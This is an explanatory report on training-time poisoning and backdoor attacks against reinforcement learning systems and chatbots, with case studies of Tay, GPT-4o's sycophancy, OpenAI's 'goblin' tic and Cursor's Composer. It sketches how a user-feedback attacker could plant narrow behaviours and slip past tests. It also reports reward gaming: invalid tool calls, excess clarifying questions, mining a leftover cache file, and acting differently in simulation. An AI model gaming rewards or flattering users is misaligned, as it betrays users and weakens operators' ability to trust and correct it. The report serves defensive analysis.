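# Training-time attacks on deployed reinforcement learning systems: who can tamper with training, and what defends against it

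## How reinforcement learning systems are trained, and who can tamper with the process

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions earn more. Engineers have used RL to train game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars, and it is now a standard stage in training the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The operator, the organisation that trains and deploys the system, seldom makes everything the system learns from. Simulators, practice tasks, starting models and human ratings often come from outside. In a training-time attack, someone deliberately interferes with one of these inputs so that the system learns something its operator did not intend.

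### A robot at a crossing

In a simple example, a small delivery robot is at a junction that another robot may be crossing. The state describes the situation at one moment, here either "occupied" or "clear". The action is what the robot does next, either "wait" or "go". After each action, the robot receives a reward, which is a number for that step alone, and enters a new state. The reward is −1 for waiting, +10 for crossing safely and −100 for colliding. An occupied junction is always clear one step later. A run ends when the robot has crossed or crashed.

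The return is the sum of the rewards over the run. Most RL systems multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, waiting once and then crossing gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses its next action. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For a robot that always goes when the junction is clear, the Q-values are these:

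| State | Q-value of "wait" | Q-value of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 8 | −100 |
| Clear | 8 | 10 |

The rows show that the best policy is to wait while the junction is occupied, then go. Real systems have far too many states to list in a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values or directly outputs the probability of each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters based on experience.

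This arrangement is formally called a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer a partially observable version, in which the system receives only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image.

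This matters for security because the learner has no access to the MDP its operator intended, only to the rewards and next states it receives. If an attacker changes the reward for a collision from −100 to +100, "go" at an occupied junction is worth 100, compared with 8 for waiting. The attacker could instead leave the rewards alone and make the simulator remove the other robot whenever the learner drives forward. "Go" is then worth 10, which is still more than 8. In both cases the learning algorithm works correctly and produces a robot that drives into traffic. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial on the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems' site, describes one common form of attack as simulating a different MDP whose best policy is the one the attacker wants.

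### Simulators, stored data and live use

Much robot training happens in a simulator, a program that takes in the learner's action and returns the next state. The learner can take millions of steps there without breaking expensive hardware. The operator then copies the finished policy onto the robot and, in the simplest case, stops training. In that case, an attacker has to tamper with training before the policy is copied, though the effects can appear long afterward.

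Other systems learn from stored data, an approach called offline RL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, describes the goal as learning near-optimal policies from previously collected data. The dataset holds the states, actions, rewards and next states that an earlier policy produced. The learner cannot try new actions to check whether the data is right. An attacker who edits the dataset once, before training, needs no further access.

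In online learning, the operator keeps updating the system while it is in use, with data from real users or real surroundings. Training can be tampered with for as long as this continues, including by ordinary members of the public. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) mentions news recommendation and web advertisement ranking as applications whose feedback loop makes them easy to poison, with clickbait as an example.

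Research papers use "online RL" more broadly than this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term to any learner that collects fresh samples by interacting with its environment, including a learner in a simulator that no customer uses. A result about "online" attacks therefore may not be about a deployed product. "Offline" is just as ambiguous, since Rakhsha and colleagues use it for an agent that receives a full description of the MDP and computes the best policy from that.

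### How language models learn from rewards

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, although many training methods treat a whole answer as one action and give it one reward. Developers first train the model to predict text from very large collections (pretraining), then train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then apply RL. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, point out that RL is typically the last stage, so no later training removes what it has reinforced.

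Preference feedback uses human judgements as the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps. First, the operator trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the operator collects comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Third, the operator optimises the language model against the reward model's scores. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores, so it depends only on the difference between the scores.

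Direct methods train the language model without a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) counts direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) among them. DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad, which suits chatbots with upvote and downvote buttons.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and awards 1 or 0. No human rates the answer at this stage, but whoever wrote the stored solutions has already decided which answers count as correct.

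Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for updating a model from such scores. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Training makes the correct answer more likely because it scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the others less likely because they scored 0.25 below it. Many versions also divide these differences by the spread of the group's scores. When all the answers score the same, the differences are zero and the reward provides no training signal for that question. Because GRPO uses relative scores, it can reinforce an attacker's planted behaviour even when that behaviour scores low, as long as it scores higher than the model's other answers to the same question.

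### Attacks, backdoors and accidents

NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, divides attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. In a training-time attack, the attacker controls some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. In a test-time attack, which NIST calls a deployment-time attack, the attacker deceives a finished system, for example with a marking on the road that makes the robot's camera misread the junction. Removing the marking ends the test-time attack, but it would not fix a policy corrupted during training.

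Poisoning is a training-time attack that inserts or alters data, rewards, feedback or the behaviour of the environment. It can change how a system behaves for everyone, for example by making the robot reckless at every junction. A backdoor is a narrower change, planted in training, that stays hidden except when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern, a phrase or a sequence of events. In the crossing example, a backdoored robot would behave as if it had a second table of Q-values for scenes containing a certain sticker, in which "go" always had the highest value, and an unchanged original table for all other scenes.

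A backdoor therefore has to be planted and later triggered, and NIST observes that the attacker needs some control at both points. The attacker may need little control at the second, since customers will trigger the backdoor themselves if it responds to a phrase they already type.

In reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well without doing what its operator wanted, with no attacker involved. For example, a robot that earns a point for every second without a collision might park in a side street and stay there. From the outside, this may look just like poisoning, because in both cases training has reinforced behavior the operator did not ask for. To fix reward hacking, the operator has to rewrite the reward, whereas a victim of poisoning has to find out which input somebody changed and cut off that person's access.

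### What an attacker wants, knows, reaches and can afford

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. A claim that someone "can poison" a system is not very informative unless it specifies all four.

An attacker may want to make the system useless, make it do something specific, or extract private information from it. Much of the RL literature concentrates on the second goal, where the attacker wants the system to follow a complete target policy or to take one target action when a trigger is present. Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what any user can learn by querying the system. Researchers call the wide range in between gray-box.

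Read access lets an attacker see part of the training process, and write access lets them change it. An attacker can have one without the other, and their access can differ for states, actions, rewards and parameters. For example, a user who votes on a chatbot's answers writes part of the training signal without seeing how the operator uses it. The attacker's budget limits how many steps or examples they may alter, how much they may alter each one, or both.

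### The parties along the training chain

The table shows each party's usual position, but contracts and technical arrangements vary, so a party that is harmless in one set-up can be dangerous in another.

| Party | Can usually read | Can usually write |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the starting model | Its own training data and parameters, but not the later training | The parameters it hands over, with any behaviour already in them |
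| Simulator developer | Through its code, the learner's actions and the simulated states | The next states; the rewards only if the simulator computes them |
| Task-set supplier | The tasks and solutions it wrote | Tasks, stored solutions and tests, and through them the automatic reward |
| Co-trained agents (opponents or teammates) | The shared environment and the learner's visible moves | Their own actions, which form part of the learner's surroundings |
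| Raters and users | The answers in front of them | Prompts, votes, comparisons and other reactions |
| Supplier of software components | Through its code, whatever data passes through the component | The same data, before the learner uses it |
| Computing provider | Potentially everything on its machines | Potentially data, rewards, code and parameters |
| Operator | Everything under its own control | Everything under its own control; normally the victim |

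Published attacks cover this table unevenly. Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes a common distinction between a "strong" attacker, who runs the training on the client's behalf and can change states, actions and rewards at every step, and a "weak" one, who can tamper only with the environment while the client trains the system. Vyas objects that most of the backdoor literature assumes an attacker with very high privileges, in effect those of a computing provider or of malware on the operator's own machine. The objection is fair, because a company can choose its data centre with care and still download a simulator, a task set and a starting model from strangers. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines how attackers can compromise AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, through the training data, the base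 model and the environment.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many popular robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, while the operator's own code computes the rewards. The developer of such a simulator has neither read nor write access to the reward, but still has write access to the transition function, which was enough in the worked example above.

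A supplier's access can also grow after it delivers its product. The supplier of a starting model cannot see the operator's later training. In the threat model of Lai and colleagues, however, the supplied model has a dormant tendency to send its questions to an outside server run by the attacker. If that tendency becomes active during RL and the operator's training environment allows outgoing connections, the attacker can see and answer the training tasks.

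### Tampering during the run or after it

RL training alternates between two stages. First, the learner acts, and the training program stores each state, action and reward in a buffer. Then the learning algorithm reads the buffer and adjusts the policy. An attacker can tamper with either stage.

An inner-loop attack alters the data while the learner interacts with its environment. The attacker can swap the action before it reaches the environment, or change the reward or the next state before it reaches the learner. The attacker must decide immediately, without knowing how the run will end. In an outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the run is complete, reads the whole record, and alters chosen steps before the algorithm learns from them. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) introduced the outer-loop threat model and contrasted it with the inner-loop attacks of earlier work.

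An outer-loop attacker can choose a false reward more accurately than an inner-loop attacker, because the outer-loop attacker sees the finished record. To make "go" look better than "wait" at the occupied junction, the false bonus has to exceed 108 points, since −100 plus the bonus must be more than 8. An inner-loop attacker who does not know these values has to guess. A bonus of 50 would have no effect, while an enormous one might succeed but stand out in the logs, or make the robot seek out occupied junctions. An outer-loop attacker can estimate from the record what followed each step and set the bonus accordingly. The attacker can also change the stored actions. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack in which they are rewritten after the run has finished, so that the learner trains on actions that never took place in the environment.

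Published accounts differ on how much access an outer-loop attack requires because they assume different attackers. *SleeperNets* puts it at the same level as an inner-loop attack, but it compares two intruders who are both already inside the training machine. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, published two years later by an overlapping group, treats the outer-loop attack as more invasive, often requiring malware that can read and write the training machine's memory. Its inner-loop attacker is a malicious simulator developer, who doesn't need to break in because the operator installs the simulator voluntarily. Locking down the training machine is therefore a good defense against an outer-loop intruder but does not stop a malicious simulator.

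### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or examples that the attacker alters. Rates are comparable only if they use the same unit. For a robot, 1% may mean one time step in a hundred, whereas for a language model it may mean one complete example in a hundred. A low rate can still mean many altered steps, since 0.1% of ten million is 10,000.

The attack success rate records how often the attacker's chosen behaviour appears when the trigger or the target question is present. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, an exact match is too strict a test, so Rathbun and colleagues measure the distance between the action taken and the target action. The success rate should also be compared with how often a clean robot behaves the same way. If a clean robot would drive forward in most of the same scenes, a success rate of 80% is little evidence that the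 attack worked. As a related control, Vyas's definition of a backdoor requires an untampered policy to perform about equally well with and without the trigger, because otherwise the trigger might simply confuse any robot.

Benign return measures how well the tampered system does its ordinary task when no trigger is present. Researchers compare it with the return of a clean system trained in the same way. The attacker wants the gap between the two to be as small as possible.

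High benign return is what makes a backdoor the harder problem. When poisoning ruins performance across the board, NIST notes, ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it, and the operator can withhold the system or retrain it. A backdoored system passes those same tests. More testing of the same kind may not help either, because the formal treatment in *SleeperNets* places triggered states entirely outside the set of states that normal operation visits. Ten million ordinary test runs then contain the sticker no more often than ten runs do. A tester would have to guess the trigger, out of all the patterns, phrases and event sequences that might serve as one. (Some attacks use triggers that do belong to ordinary scenes, and against those long testing has at least a chance.)

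Sequential decisions make matters worse because one wrong action puts the system into a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the damage may appear many steps later. Online learning also makes testing harder, since a test covers only the version tested, which the next update may replace within hours.

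## Chatbots whose behaviour shifted through user feedback and reward signals

In 2016, hostile users set out to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users, and later that year OpenAI's newer models began mentioning goblins far too often. Neither OpenAI episode involved an attacker, but OpenAI explained the causes of both in much more detail than Microsoft did for Tay.

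### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. People were supposed to help the bot learn by chatting with it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Tay quickly gained over 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets. It also attracted a campaign of abuse, which MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes to users of the message board 4chan. They sent Tay racist and offensive messages, often with a "repeat after me" command that made the bot post whatever they had typed. Tay soon began sending similar messages to people who had not asked for them, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch.

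A Microsoft spokesperson blamed Tay's behaviour on "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this one. The hostile intent is therefore well established, but how the attack affected Tay is much less clear. As PCWorld noted, Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and the popular theory that Tay learned the phrases it repeated was unconfirmed.

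Tay's behaviour has at least three possible explanations. Tay may have echoed users on command, in which case removing the command would have solved the problem. It may have stored users' phrases and reused them in other conversations. Or Microsoft may have been updating the model itself from its conversations with users, which would make the incident a training-time attack in the full sense.

MITRE attributes Tay's behaviour to learning, saying that Tay used its conversations as training data and that attackers skewed that data towards abuse. In one exchange, described in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's answer mentioned Hitler. Echoing cannot explain that answer, but Tay could have picked up the association from text that Microsoft had collected before the launch. A critic's blog post, flyingpenguin's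 *Repeat After Me*, argues that Tay learned nothing and ran on a library of hand-written rules, including an old "repeat after me" rule that Microsoft's quality checks should have caught. This explains the echoed tweets well but the Gervais answer poorly.

Nobody has shown that Tay used RL, and none of these accounts identifies a reward that Microsoft trained it to earn. If Tay did learn from its users, it may just have imitated them, so the evidence doesn't support citing it as a case of reward poisoning.

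Fortune (2016) quoted a critic who thought Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies or had staff moderate Tay for the first few days, even if that slowed its answers. Tay already gave canned replies on a few sensitive subjects, so a longer blocklist would only have extended an existing measure. Moderation would probably have helped more, because it puts a delay between what one user types and what everyone else sees. The same delay can protect training if the operator keeps new conversations out of the training data until someone has checked them.

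### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This time RL was certainly involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. These votes are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users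 sometimes vote for the more agreeable answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose someone describes a bad business plan and the model writes two answers, one frank and one flattering. The operator's main reward gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on user votes gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If votes carry 20% of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they carry 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer scores higher once votes carry more than 37.5% of the weight, even though the main reward still favours the frank one.

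OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check and that the changes in the update together weakened that signal's influence. The company did not publish the reward signals' weights or say what the primary signal was. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It reported no experiment in which it trained the same model without the votes, which would have been the clearest test of their effect.

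Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy in particular and had no release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

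The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because training had also rewarded the model for winning votes, a model that had learned to flatter should do well in such a test even if its answers had become worse. In a real attack, someone with enough accounts could distort the training signal and, if some of those accounts landed in the trial, also distort the test meant to catch the problem.

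The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, on a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI recovered quickly partly because the change was so obvious and partly because it still had the old model.

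Users supplied the votes, but OpenAI chose to train on them and decided how much they should count. Nothing OpenAI has published about the episode suggests that anyone voted in order to change the model. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People vote on an answer moments after reading it, when flattery is still pleasant and its harms have yet to appear. OpenAI therefore said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to flattery, but it would do little against fake accounts, because an attacker could use them to report satisfaction over the long term too.

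OpenAI also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented facts) as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates and consider an opt-in trial phase. These measures should make another broad change in personality easier to catch, but they are less suited to catching a manipulation that affects only a few questions, which testers might never ask. Neither of OpenAI's two write-ups describes limits on how much any one group of user accounts can contribute to the reward, though OpenAI was not trying to fix hostile voting.

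### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

As part of its response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities for ChatGPT. One personality it later offered, "Nerdy", caused the next problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

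OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming, and the problem went unexplained until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a larger increase.

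The next investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained some of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

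That did not explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit rewarded under the Nerdy instructions had spread to conversations without them.

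This kind of spread would be a problem for someone planting a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour might appear in ordinary tests. But this is a single case of a harmless verbal tic, and OpenAI had not tried to confine it to the Nerdy setting. An attacker would probably train the model to behave normally whenever the trigger was absent.

The habit also continued after OpenAI removed its cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. Answers that a model writes during RL can become examples for later training, which makes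 the tic more common in the next round of answers. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

The same thing could happen after a real attack. Cutting off the attacker's access to the reward would not remove the affected model's answers from training data the operator had already saved and reused, so the operator would also need to know which data came from that model.

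OpenAI controlled the faulty reward throughout, and its account does not attribute the problem to user votes or malice. This looks like a mild case of reward hacking. About four months passed between the first count in November and the retirement of the personality in March, even though OpenAI could inspect every reward and training example and had an unusual word to search for. A slight political slant, or a preference for one company's products, would be much harder to count.

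### Has anyone done this deliberately since Tay?

Of these three episodes, only Tay involved hostile users. The other two show that a reward or feedback signal can change a chatbot already in wide use. An attack would require this, but neither episode is evidence that an attacker has succeeded.

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue separates real incidents from researchers' exercises. Apart from Tay, none of its first 62 case studies describes users steering a chatbot's training. The closest is a 2020 incident in which someone submitted many altered copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspected malware. Some of the copies would not run but were still classified as part of that family. MITRE calls this poisoning, but it did not involve a chatbot or a reward.

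Other cases resemble feedback manipulation but are not examples of it. In one exercise, a researcher hid instructions in a shared document that planted false facts in ChatGPT's memory, where they persisted across conversations. This changed the notes ChatGPT keeps for a particular user but did not change the model.

A catalogue like this includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so the absence of an attack from it is weak evidence that the attack hasn't happened. Attackers may also have had little reason to poison feedback, because they would have to wait for the operator to retrain the model. Many of the catalogue's recent cases instead involve prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over an already trained system immediately.

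Getting enough accounts may not be a major obstacle. MITRE includes a report by Anthropic that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The aim was to collect answers, but a campaign to cast votes would also need many accounts.

Researchers have poisoned votes in experiments, and a possible kind of target exists, since the software company Cursor trains a coding model on its users' reactions. If someone has tried this on a commercial product, the evidence is probably in the operator's voting records, which outsiders cannot see.

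## Cursor's Composer: a coding model retrained on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Composer is the company's own model for this agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions. GPT-4o's training also used its users' votes, but Cursor retrains Composer several times a day, so one user's reaction can affect the model for everyone else within hours.

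### From a reaction to a new model

Composer first learns in simulated coding environments. A programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the programmer, who gives vague instructions and changes their mind, is much harder. Training on live use avoids this problem because the users are real.

The live loop starts when Cursor deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to customers. The editor on each customer's machine records what the customer does with the model's work, and Cursor's servers turn these records into rewards. One cycle takes in billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Cursor then adjusts all the weights and runs the updated model through its test suites. If the results show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it. The cycle takes about five hours.

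Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, Federico Cassano, said only that the company looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Suppose users dislike a checkpoint's habit of rewriting their code comments. A few updates later the habit has almost gone, but further training on the old complaints would keep pushing against it and might produce a model that leaves comments alone even when they have become wrong. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as one reason to avoid older data.

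Even fresh data is noisy, partly because a live user sees only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explained in the Sequoia Capital interview that in simulation a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and GRPO can compare the attempts. A single bad reaction from a user could mean that the model did badly, that the task was impossible or that the user was in a hurry. Cursor therefore needs large batches to average out this noise. If every reward were +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of 1,000 rewards would typically differ from zero by about 0.03, and the average of 100,000 by about 0.003. An improvement that raised the average reward by 0.01 would be lost in the noise of the smaller batch but visible in the larger one.

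Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in A/B trials. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much these gains matter in practice. The first two measures may also be close to the signals used to build the reward, the same weakness that affected OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o. Still, keeping code in a working project is a more demanding test of approval than clicking a thumbs-up.

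### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

The first case involved tool calls, the formatted requests by which a model asks the editor to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. On hard tasks, honest attempts usually failed and received a negative reward, which made them less likely in future. Invalid calls carried no such penalty, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed the problem.

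The second case was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it is not penalised for code it doesn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This is good practice when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer never did worse by asking more questions. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but has not published the new formula.

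Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each attempted hack "becomes a bug report". The clarifying questions only partly support this argument, because the reward kept favouring them, despite users' reactions, until Cursor's staff stepped in. The argument also assumes that the people reacting want a better model.

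### Analysis: what an ordinary account could influence

Cursor's post covers reward hacking but not hostile users, and none of the company's posts about Composer describes an attack. Any threat model for the training loop therefore has to be inferred from its published design.

Suppose an attacker wants Composer to recommend a particular software package, or to choose an insecure setting, whenever someone asks about one narrow subject. The attacker has ordinary accounts and cannot see the rewards or weights. They can supply their own prompts and code, keep or delete the model's edits, and send pleased or angry follow-ups. They can also query each new checkpoint to see whether anything has changed.

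Attackers may have further access, because the record of a reaction is created on their own machine. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) shows how simple such a record can be. It describes how RLinf, an open-source RL project, imitated the loop that Cursor had earlier built for its autocomplete model, Tab. In RLinf's version, the editor plug-in reports "accepted" when the user presses the Tab key, and "not accepted" if ten seconds pass without it. A script could send either message without anyone using the editor. Cursor's servers may check for this, but the company has not said that they do.

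Cursor's data controls don't keep attackers out either. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may train on prompts, code and editor actions, so an attacker would switch it off. Privacy Mode protects honest customers' code, but it also keeps their genuine reactions out of training, where they would have helped offset false ones.

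On-policy training gives Cursor some protection. An attacker can reward only what Composer writes, so if it never recommends the package, there is nothing to reinforce. The attacker could ask for the package by name and then approve the result, but that mainly teaches the model to obey the request, which it already did. Composer could start using the package even when prompts don't name it, much as goblin references in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality, but nobody has shown that this would happen here.

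### Analysis: how far the crowd dilutes one attacker

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one cycle covers 100,000 sessions and the attacker runs 20 of them, or 0.02%. If the attacker wants to change how Composer writes code in general, the other users' sessions will far outweigh the attacker's. But if the target is an obscure library that only 20 honest users ask about in that cycle, the attacker supplies half of the evidence about it.

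A narrow topic is probably less protected for this reason, though the attacker's advantage is smaller than that fraction suggests. Each update averages over the entire batch, so 20 sessions move the weights very little, and training on other subjects changes many of the same weights. However, nothing in particular makes the rest of the batch push the weights the other way, and a new checkpoint every five hours gives the attacker about 33 chances a week to push again. Cursor has published no measurement of this effect. A few hundred hostile votes have changed a language model's answers in laboratory experiments, but those experiments did not use a training loop like Cursor's.

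Large batches are also a weaker defence against a coordinated group than against noise. Honest users' accidents are independent and tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker's reactions all push the average in the same direction. In the earlier example with 100,000 random rewards, replacing 1% of them with +1 would raise the average by 0.01, about three times as much as it usually varies by chance.

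Honest users could undo the damage if they disliked what the model had learned. As the planted behaviour became more common, more of them would encounter it and react badly. This works for a package that fails to install, but much less well for an insecure setting in code that runs, because the user keeps the edit and Cursor records a success. Jackson and colleagues note that most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, long before anyone is likely to find a security hole.

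Two of Cursor's plans would weaken the protection that comes from learning from many users. The company is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or types of work, which would learn from far fewer people. An attack on one organisation's version would at least stay inside that organisation, where the accounts belong to known employees. Cursor also expects agents to work for hours between user reactions, so each training cycle would contain fewer reactions and each reaction would have more influence.

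### Analysis: would the tests notice?

Cursor's main test suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the tasks as large and vaguely worded, with a median of 181 changed lines. The team runs separate tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, responds to interruptions and refrains from editing when someone has only asked a question. It also watches for odd habits during the simulated stage of training, and found the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

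These tests would probably catch a broad change. For example, a model that avoided edits everywhere would do badly on CursorBench. But a change confined to one library would show up only if a test involved that library, and Cursor's engineers have no special reason to use it. Even then, the test could miss an insecure setting, because the code can still do what the task asks. Cursor's separate test of code quality might catch the setting, but only if the grading rules cover that weakness.

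More realistic tests would not solve this, because realism adds no tests for rare libraries. It helps with a different problem. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes recognize a simulated environment and behave differently in it. Cursor already runs its evaluations on a copy of the production software, which helps with that.

Limiting how much each account can contribute to a training cycle would stop one person from flooding it with sessions, but it would do little against the attacker with 20 sessions out of 100,000. To counter that attacker, Cursor would have to measure influence topic by topic. It could then hold back any change that depends on a few accounts until more unrelated users have reacted. This would slow learning on rare subjects, where the model may most need to improve, and an attacker could respond by opening more accounts.

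Even after Cursor blocked the source of an attack, the model would keep the habit it had learned, as with OpenAI's goblins. To remove the habit, Cursor would have to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and retrain on the honest reactions collected since then, which would by then be old, off-policy data.

### Cursor since March 2026, and other companies

Later publications say little about the loop. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes more reward hacking in artificial tasks, where Cursor had deleted features from existing programs and asked the model to rebuild them. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. Cursor found these tricks with AI monitoring agents. Similar agents could search user reactions for signs of coordination, but Cursor does not mention using them for that.

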